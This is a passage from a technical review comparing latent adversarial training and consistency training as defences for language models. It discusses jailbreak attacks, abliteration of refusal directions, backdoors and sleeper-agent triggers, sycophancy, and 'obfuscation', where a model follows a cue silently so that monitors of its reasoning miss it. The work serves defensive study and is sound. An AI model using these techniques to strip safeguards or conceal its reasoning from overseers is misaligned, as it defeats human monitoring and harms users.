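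Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a good answer $y^+$ and a bad answer $y^-$. The search and the model minimise the same pair of losses with the answers swapped:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\delta) = -\log P_\theta(y^- \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y^+ \mid x, \delta)\bigr)$$

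$$L_{\text{defence}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x, \delta) - \log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(y^- \mid x, \delta)\bigr)$$

The defence loss combines the toward and away terms from HarmBench, computed while the activations are perturbed. The developer has to supply examples of the bad behaviour but doesn't need to know which inputs cause it. On Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both of those attacks push the model towards a particular opening, which may be why targeted LAT's training against a particular bad answer helped. Untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance.

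### One training step

A step of targeted LAT runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts with their good and bad answers, and a batch of harmless conversations.
2. Choose several layers and place a perturbation, initially small or zero, on the residual stream at each. Perturb only the prompt's tokens, because the search and the model work with different answers.
3. With the weights frozen, compute how each perturbation affects the attack loss and move it in the direction that lowers the loss. If it has grown longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back. Repeat, typically 8 to 16 times.
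4. Freeze the perturbations, compute the defence loss and update the weights.
5. Remove the perturbations, compute a loss on the harmless conversations and include it in the update.

For the harmless data, Sheshadri and colleagues tried both the usual token loss and a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The KL penalty generally worked better.

An invented example shows why the harmless data matters. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (6, 6) and a harmless one has (0, 0). The model uses the logistic function to turn a refusal score into a probability, and the optimiser can move the harmful activation by a distance of 4.

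| Refusal score | Harmful, undisturbed | Harmful, worst disturbance | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_2 - 3$ | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2 - 3$ | 95% | 54% | 5% |
| $h_2 - 1$ | 99% | 73% | 27% |

With the score $h_2 - 3$, the loss is only 0.05, so ordinary refusal training barely changes the model. Under the worst disturbance the loss is 1.31, so training continues to change it. Training can make refusal depend on both numbers, which makes the same disturbance less effective, or it can make the model refuse more requests of every kind. Refusing everything lowers the defence loss faster, and only the loss on harmless data prevents it.

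### Jailbreaks: the 2024 results

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with plain refusal training, R2D2, embedding-space training, and embedding-space training combined with LAT. Measured in passes through the model, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training, while embedding-space training used 9 times as much, with or without LAT. The version with LAT took about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of safety and general performance, and it had the best average robustness of the four methods.

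LAT had little room to improve on embedding-space training, though. Embedding-space training alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Most of the compute saved relative to R2D2 therefore comes from searching over vectors instead of strings, regardless of which layer is perturbed.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent.

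| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding-space training with LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

LAT made the model more robust but slightly lowered its accuracy on MMLU, to 61.3%, compared with 63.8% for the original model and 63.9% after refusal training. The researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge marked as successful attacks were false positives. The HarmBench judge counted many more successes but ranked the methods similarly. People could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand.

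He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested latent and embedding-space training separately on models that classify text. On a Llama-3.1-8B classifier of film reviews, GCG succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 58% after R2D2, 8% after embedding-space training and 2% after LAT. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it succeeded 35% of the time after R2D2, 35% after embedding-space training and 10% after LAT. This suggests that perturbing deeper layers adds some protection. But LAT updated all the weights while embedding-space training updated only a small adapter, so the choice of layer may not be the only cause of the difference. Results from film-review classifiers also may not hold for chat models.

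### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is bad behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training prompts. Targeted LAT can work without the trigger if the optimiser finds perturbations to the model's activations that produce the bad behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models from a public competition that answered harmful requests helpfully when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained each model with DPO on a general collection of harmless and harmful answers, with and without LAT. A reward model then scored each model's answers to prompts with the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

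| Backdoor | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO raised three of these scores by several points, but all four stayed negative. In the fifth model, DPO strengthened the backdoor, leaving a score of −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT removed the backdoor in all five models. LAT helped DPO much more than approximate triggers guessed by a competition team did. On prompts without the trigger, LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point, though the loss was 2.3 points in one run with guessed triggers.

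Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five backdoors that all produced the same kind of bad behaviour, and the developer knew roughly what that behaviour was. These tests can't establish that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents" (models that behave well until they meet a trigger), although the paper suggests it does. Earlier, Casper and colleagues hid nonsense responses behind keywords in Llama-2-7B-Chat and used untargeted LAT, which has no information about the response. LAT removed these trojans better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of both methods, and of random perturbation, made the trojans more entrenched. LAT therefore seems most useful when a developer can describe the failure but can't find its trigger.

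### Unlearning and the two-example test

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent uses a token loss to make hazardous text less likely. RMU uses an activation loss to push the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random target. In both cases, they optimised perturbations to the activations so that the model would predict the hazardous text well, then trained the model on the unlearning loss with those perturbations applied.

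LAT lowered the gradient-ascent model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 37.4% to 26.9%, where guessing gives 25%. It lowered the RMU model's score on cybersecurity questions from 28.4% to 24.4%. The researchers then took two examples of hazardous text and trained each model on them up to 20 times. The table gives the highest accuracy reached, in percent.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
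| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

Without LAT, retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model, compared with 59.9% with LAT. Part of this difference comes from the lower starting point of the LAT models. LAT left less knowledge accessible both before and after retraining, but did not always make the recovery smaller. In cybersecurity, the RMU models with and without LAT both regained 6.6 percentage points. In biology, the gradient-ascent model regained 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 with it.

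Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses it. They conclude that their results support this but do not yet confirm it, and they did not examine the mechanisms inside the models. Two examples could restore most of the lost knowledge, which suggests that much of the circuitry was still there.

Refusal training, DPO and gradient ascent, which use token losses, all became more robust when the optimiser perturbed the activations during training. So did RMU, which uses an activation loss. A developer with a good token loss can therefore keep it and still act on the activations.

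### What happens to the refusal direction

In the two-number example, the best response to perturbation was to spread refusal over more of the activation. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected something similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, they took the differences between the model's activations on paired harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. The top two directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in the original model and about 74% after untargeted LAT. The second direction's share rose from 5% to 20%, so refusal did spread to another direction, but the first direction's share also grew.

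The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and measured how often it still refused harmful requests. The original model refused 20.4% of them, the LAT model 16.9% and a model trained in embedding space 38.1%. The error margins of the first two figures overlap, so LAT may not have made refusal easier to remove, but it clearly did not make it harder. Removing the LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in the other two models. These results come from one older model, with perturbations at a single early layer.

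Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained directly against this attack. Every four training steps, their method, ReFAT, computes a new refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes that direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests, rather than running an inner search for a perturbation, and uses a token loss to train the model to refuse anyway.

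Yu and colleagues had evidence that text attacks work through the same direction. When they reset the activation along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, attacks that had succeeded mostly stopped working. They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but they compared it only with 99 random vectors, which is a much weaker test than searching for the worst one. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B in percent.

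| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Embedding space | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

ReFAT was trained against the attack in the last column, so its lead there is expected. Its results against GCG and PAIR are better evidence that the training generalises, and it needed about a tenth of the compute of LAT. The LAT model, released by Sheshadri and colleagues, was trained on different data. GCG still defeated ReFAT with strings that led the model to answer in another language or in slang, which is very different from the English instructions Yu and colleagues used to compute the direction.

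An attacker with the weights can remove the refusal direction permanently, an edit known as abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) simulates this edit during training, at whichever layer the edit does the most damage. The method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% on a model with no other defence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach, removing the direction at random during training.

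Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that such training protects against one estimate of the direction. Harmful and harmless activations remain easy to tell apart, so an attacker can compute a new direction from other prompts or at another layer. INSEP instead lowers a measure of how separable the two groups are along the refusal direction:

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

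Token losses preserve the model's refusals and helpful answers, so refusal must depend on something other than that direction. Brugere and colleagues retrained LAT, ReFAT, ART, rerouting and two other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. INSEP had the best average score for safety and usefulness combined, but its developers designed that score and ran the benchmark. The benchmark did not cover fine-tuning on harmful data.

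Changing only the training text can also protect the refusal direction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on longer, more varied refusals. After abliteration, a Llama-2 7B model still refused 92.7% of harmful requests and a small Qwen model 90.9%. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a likely reason, based on a model with 1 billion weights. Repetitive refusal openings concentrate the training gradients in a few directions, and varied openings spread them out. Developers can therefore vary the refusals before they try an inner search for adversarial perturbations, although none of the experiments cited here compares the two approaches on the same data.

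### Layers, perturbation size and data

Casper and colleagues got their best results from a single early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues found that four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one, and most later recipes use the same arrangement. Intervening only near the output seems to be a mistake. When He and colleagues placed a small trainable correction at different layers of a classifier, late placement left it much more vulnerable to GCG. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token of the prompt, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20.

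Limits on perturbation size, like steering strengths, don't carry over from one model to another. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a maximum length of 2 with 8 search steps on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 6 with 16 steps. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore scale the limit to the model, setting it at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Varying this limit and the strength of their preference loss produced models ranging from robust but useless to less robust than the original. Using a single large step in their search gave similar robustness with slightly worse usefulness. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains under random perturbations instead of searching for them, then blends the new weights with the original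 ones to limit the damage.

Poor training data can teach a model to react to phrasing instead of harm. The harmful requests used in training are often commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a dangerous request worded politely. Standard benchmarks can miss this because evaluators often run them without the chat format, and a model that refuses nearly everything in a chat may still score well. Evaluators should use the chat format to test both safety and usefulness, and include harmless commands and politely worded harmful requests.

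The content of the training data may matter more than the amount. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT usually requires more than 150,000 examples, but that training on statements about personality traits instead of harmful requests gives comparable robustness with 1,000 times fewer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that the optimiser pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree.

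LAT training can also be unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues had to handle numerical errors and mix in ordinary fine-tuning to keep training stable, and they could not get a combination of R2D2 and LAT to train reliably. All their models had fewer than 10 billion weights. The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues extends LAT to 14 billion, which is still far smaller than the largest models in use. A developer applying LAT to those models would have to search again for suitable layers and perturbation sizes.

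## The same data with two objectives: matching tokens or matching activations

Most comparisons between token losses and activation losses also change other things. Representation rerouting trains on harmful answers and refusal training trains on refusals, so a difference in results may come from the text rather than the loss. Consistency training allows a fairer comparison because the developer can match either tokens or activations using the same pairs of prompts. Each pair has a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which adds something misleading to the same request, such as the user's wrong guess or a role-play. The model already handles the clean prompt well, so its own behaviour there serves as the target for the wrapped one.

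### One pair of prompts, two losses

The token version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from 2024 that Irpan and colleagues compared with their own activation consistency training (ACT). Let $x_c$ be the clean prompt, $x_w$ the wrapped prompt and $\theta_0$ the original weights. For BCT, the developer samples an answer $y$ from the original model on the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

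$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x_w, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_c)$$

ACT needs no answer. Its loss is the squared distance between the two prompts' activations, averaged over all layers $\ell$ and over a set $S$ of token positions:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\; t \in S} \bigl\lVert h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x_w) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x_c) \bigr\rVert^2$$

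The set $S$ covers only the ending that the two prompts share. Suppose the wrapper is a hint placed before a question. The question's tokens occur in both prompts, but their activations differ because in the wrapped prompt they follow the hint, so training can match them. The hint's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Tokens in a shared opening would already have the same activations in both prompts, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching every position, but training was more stable on the shared ending. A drawback of this restriction is that when a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared ending may shrink to the few formatting tokens that close the user's turn.

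An invented example shows how the two losses can disagree. The question is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and in the wrapped prompt the user prefers A. Each activation consists of two numbers, and the model's probability of answering B is the logistic function of $2h_1 - 3$. The clean prompt gives the activation (2, 1), and the sampled answer is B.

| Activation on the wrapped prompt | Probability of B | BCT loss | ACT loss |
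| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3), before training | 27% | 1.31 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 99% | 0.01 | 8 |
| (1.4, 1) | 45% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| (2, 1), same as the clean prompt | 73% | 0.31 | 0 |

Moving to (4, 3) nearly eliminates the BCT loss but moves the activation further from its clean value. Moving to (1.4, 1) removes most of the ACT loss, but the model still prefers the wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues saw this split between the two losses in Gemma 3 4B.

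Before ACT training, an experiment tested whether matching activations could work at all. Gemma 2 2B ran on wrapped prompts while its activations were overwritten with those from the clean prompts, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time without patching, 65% with a single middle layer overwritten, and 86% with every layer overwritten. ACT training later reached 64% on the same model, so its gain was less than half that of patching every layer. The patching covered the whole prompt, though, while ACT covers only its ending.

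### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in the first comparison

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer. They tested on MMLU with and without such suggestions. In the table, "resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not pick the suggested answer.

| Model | Untrained: resists / MMLU | BCT: resists / MMLU | ACT: resists / MMLU |
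| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

The two methods tie on the Gemma models. On Gemini, the strongest model, BCT improves resistance by more than the margin of error, but ACT does not. It also helped to take the targets from the model itself. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%.

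The methods differed more clearly on jailbreaks. Each model had between 830 and 1,330 training pairs, which combined harmful requests from HarmBench with role-plays, added strings and other wrappers. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from WildJailbreak that the model answered.

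| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | 2.1 / 92.2 | 16.9 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | 3.5 / 90.5 | 13.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 33.7 / 92.4 | 72.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 11.0 / 89.4 | 56.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 2.9 / 73.1 | 52.2 / 95.2 |

ACT worked reasonably well on the Gemma 2 models and poorly on the three newer ones. BCT's extra refusals on Gemini are partly due to how the researchers picked the final models. They trained at several learning rates and kept the model with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on separate data. Other BCT runs produced fewer needless refusals but were somewhat less safe. ACT did little to lower attack success at any setting.

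Irpan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ACT detects unsafe prompts precisely but misses many of them. The short shared endings may also be part of the reason. Training Gemini on both losses together was no better than BCT alone. The attack success rate averaged 6.6% over two test sets, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, and the share of harmless requests answered was almost the same. The best weight for the ACT loss was only 0.0001, so its gradient may have been too small relative to the BCT gradient to have much effect.

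A different activation target can do much better against jailbreaks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with about 9,900 jailbreak prompts, of which 46% succeeded. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into separate concepts, then trained the model to move its concept activations on successful jailbreaks towards the average for unsuccessful ones. After one pass through the data, the model complied with 7% of the prompts. This target is the typical state of a model that resists an attack, rather than its state on the same request in plain words, so it works even when the two prompts share no ending. However, a model pushed towards that state on every prompt would also score well.

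### Attention and MLP targets

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues added two more internal targets. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model looks. At each token, an attention head spreads weights that add up to one over the tokens so far. If $a_c$ and $a_w$ are these weights on the clean and wrapped prompts, the loss averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over heads, layers and shared positions:

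$$\mathrm{JSD}(a_c, a_w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(a_c \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(a_w \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_c + a_w)$$

This divergence is zero when the two patterns are identical and never exceeds 0.69, which keeps training stable. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the values inside the MLP layers by cosine distance. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance removed 87% of the sycophantic bias, compared with 33% for a normalised squared error.

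Gautam and colleagues measured that bias as the probability that a model chooses a wrong answer when it is suggested, minus the probability when it isn't. The table shows the share of the bias left after training, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users' stated views on a separate set of questions, where a neutral model would score 50%.

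| Method | Bias left on MMLU | Bias left on unfamiliar cues | Agreement with users' views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| ACT | 3% | 4% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 10% | 19% | 84% |
| AttCT | 8.5% | 1.9% | 84% |

All three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, while BCT barely reduced it. But none of them came close to neutral on the last measure, so learning to ignore a hint in a multiple-choice question evidently does not teach a model to stop flattering people's opinions. BCT's lead on that measure comes from one model, Gemma 3 27B, which dropped to 46% while the other four stayed above 80%.

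The results on wrapped jailbreaks are less favourable to internal targets than the paper's summary suggests. The results are attack success rates on ClearHarm, in percent, from 100 prompts per model.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
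| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

AttCT halved attack success on the Gemma models, made little difference to two others and made the safest model much less safe. MLPCT did not help. According to a note to the detailed results, the researchers did not test ACT on jailbreaks, yet their summary table lists figures for it that are identical to BCT's. So the evidence that internal targets work better against jailbreaks comes from one method and two models from the same family.

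### Prefilled answers, personas and repeated rejection

Gautam and colleagues also tested four threats in which the misleading material is not wrapped around a single request. They used only BCT against one of these, misbehaviour that returns when a prompt from training reappears. The other three allow a comparison of the two objectives.

With a prefilled answer, the misleading text comes after the whole prompt. The prompt's tokens cannot attend to anything later, so their activations are identical with and without the attack, and a loss on the shared part of the prompt gives no training signal. The researchers measured how much prefilling raised compliance on 50 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after AttCT and 0 after BCT. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 36 points before training, 80 after ACT, 36 after AttCT and 0 after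 BCT. The lack of a training signal doesn't explain why the figure rose after ACT. BCT's training also included a small loss on written refusals, which helped it here. Because the measure is a difference, a model that complied with every request even without prefilling would also score zero.

In the persona attack, the prompt contains a list of harmless biographical facts that together describe someone, such as a dictator, and the model starts answering as that person. The researchers trained Gemma 2 27B on pairs built from one harmful persona and tested it on 44 personas. The table shows results with 32 facts in the prompt. A judge model scored alignment from 0 to 100.

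| Method | Adopts harmful persona | Alignment, harmful personas | Alignment, harmless personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 98 |

BCT generalised from one persona to all the others. Training on Gandhi instead gave the same result, so the model had learned not to adopt any identity from biographical facts, even a harmless one. The untrained model adopted harmless identities 97% of the time, while the BCT model never did. A developer whose users enjoy role-play might not want this.

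The third threat is repeated rejection. A simulated user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, and the model's replies grow distressed. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 3 27B's last-turn replies that were highly distressed.

| Training | Open-ended requests | Maths puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4 | 46.7 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
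| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| AttCT | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| MLPCT | 88.8 | 94.7 |

BCT also nearly stopped the model from using a command that it had been told would delete it and end the conversation. On open-ended requests, the rate of use fell from 42% to 2%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the internal methods' failure to a mismatch between the prompts. The clean prompt is just the original question, while the wrapped one contains a long exchange of rejected answers, so that exchange has no clean activations to match. BCT avoids the problem by using a calm reply as the target, which in some cases another model had rewritten to improve its tone. This comparison is less controlled than the one on sycophancy because BCT used information about the desired behaviour that the internal losses did not.

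### Transfer between threats

Developers who train a model against one failure would like that training to protect against others. Gautam and colleagues took three versions of Gemma 3 27B, each trained on a single threat, and tested each version on all four threats. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Trained on | Sycophantic bias left | Jailbreak success | Distress score (0–10) | Compliance added by prefilling |
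| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks transferred well to some other threats. It removed more than half of the sycophantic bias and most of the distress, though the training data included neither kind of prompt. The researchers attribute this to the threats needing the same correction, keeping the model's behavior steady when the context pushes it the wrong way.

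The appendix contradicts the most alarming result in the main text. The main text reports that training the model to stay calm under rejection raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87, because the model learned to keep engaging when it should have refused. The appendix gives the same numbers, for the same model, training and requests, as *refusal* rates, and describes the change as a gain of 38 percentage points in safety. If the appendix is correct, the training made the model much safer, and the entry in the table should be about 0.13. Until the researchers correct one of the two, this result can't support a claim in either direction.

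The persona tests give better evidence of harmful transfer. When the biographical facts came before the question, the rejection-trained BCT model scored higher on alignment than the untrained model (62.5 against 52.6). When the same facts came after the question, training lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0, with drops for all five personas tested. The three internal methods stayed within about three points of the untrained model. Moving the same text changed the effect of BCT training from helpful to harmful, so a test of transfer needs more than one format for each threat.

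### Why the two jailbreak results conflict

BCT sharply reduced jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B in the first study but did not help on the same model in the second. The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Irpan and colleagues | Gautam and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClearHarm success before training | 76.4% | 49% |
| ClearHarm success after BCT | 11.0% | 51% |
| Training data | 830 to 1,330 pairs per model, from HarmBench | 164 requests with up to four wrappers each, from WildJailbreak |
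| What training changed | All the attention weights | A small LoRA adapter on the attention weights |
| Length or selection of training | Best run from a range of learning rates | 500 steps |
| Wrapped test prompts | 1,068 | 100 |

The untrained model's scores differ by 27 points between the two studies, so the two sets of attacks cannot be the same. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of jailbreaks, some of which also appeared in training, and these familiar attacks may account for part of BCT's success. The second study's test is small, but its margin of error, about 10 points either way, is far too small to hide a drop like the one in the first study. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the judge is an unlikely cause of the difference.

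The most likely explanation is that Gautam and colleagues ran a weaker version of BCT. In their experiments it also failed on sycophancy, leaving 92% of the MMLU bias on this model, whereas Irpan and colleagues had found a clear improvement. Fewer examples, a small adapter or a poorly suited learning rate could each cause this. But the adapter trained on jailbreaks sharply reduced sycophancy and distress in the transfer tests. It even reduced sycophantic bias more than BCT trained on sycophancy did, which is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation. Rerunning Gautam and colleagues' study with the data and learning-rate search from Irpan and colleagues would show which differences matter. Neither study shows that token training or activation training is better against jailbreaks in general.

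### What the two kinds of training change inside the model

Gautam and colleagues also compared the trained models' activations. They took versions of Gemma 3 4B trained on sycophancy and, for each method, averaged the shift away from the original model's activations over a set of prompts:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_x \bigl[ h_{\text{trained}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) \bigr]$$

At layer 13, the three internal methods (ACT, AttCT and MLPCT) produced similar shifts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention outputs and 0.79 at the MLP outputs. BCT's shift was almost orthogonal to theirs at that layer and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did not produce the shared direction. Training on any one of the internal losses also lowered the other two, while training with BCT mostly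 lowered only its own loss. So the internal methods seem to find much the same solution, although each matches a different part of the network.

This comparison has a weakness because BCT had not worked on this model, whose MMLU bias was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. The distinct direction may therefore be specific to the failed run rather than a general effect of token training. The earlier result from Irpan and colleagues is more convincing on this point, because their BCT run on the same model reduced sycophancy and still pushed the activations apart.

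Two further experiments tested whether the shifts cause the change in behaviour. In the first, the researchers added a method's shift at one layer, then subtracted its effect on the residual stream at a later layer. This almost eliminated the change in the model's answers for all four methods. The design of a transformer nearly guarantees that result, since a layer can influence later ones only through the residual stream. In the second, more informative experiment, copying a single activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy on questions that the original got wrong and the ACT model got right. However, a late layer may already hold much of the final answer, so this does not show where in the model the hint loses its influence. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism, and they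 studied only one small model and one threat in this way.

### Matching a rate instead of an answer

BCT also trains a model not to mention the cue, because the target answer comes from a prompt without the cue and so never mentions it. Neither attack success nor sycophancy scores measure this side effect. The model can lower the loss by ignoring the cue, or by following it without saying so. The second outcome, known as obfuscation, would hide the problem from anyone who monitors the model's written reasoning.

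Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained the models with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them with that cue and five others on very hard multiple-choice questions. When adding the cue had switched the model to the suggested answer, BCT substantially reduced how often the model mentioned the cue. This was true for the trained cue and, on average, for the others. A control model trained the same way, but with no cue in either prompt, kept mentioning it.

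Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), looks at a single property of the answer, such as whether it agrees with the suggestion. The model answers each version of a prompt many times. Let $p_c$ and $p_w$ be the shares of answers that show the property on the clean and wrapped prompts, and let $T$ be 1 if a particular answer shows it and 0 if not. An answer to the wrapped prompt receives the reward

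$$r = -(p_w - p_c)(T - p_w)$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. Choosing the suggested answer then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other choice gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the other answers more common until the two rates are equal. The reward doesn't directly depend on whether the model discusses the hint.

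On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching more than RMCT. On the other cues, the two did equally well on Llama, but on gpt-oss-20b RMCT reduced switching and BCT did not on average, mainly because it made the model more vulnerable to the only cue that spans two turns. RMCT largely preserved mentions of the cue, except on gpt-oss-20b with the trained cue, where they became less common.

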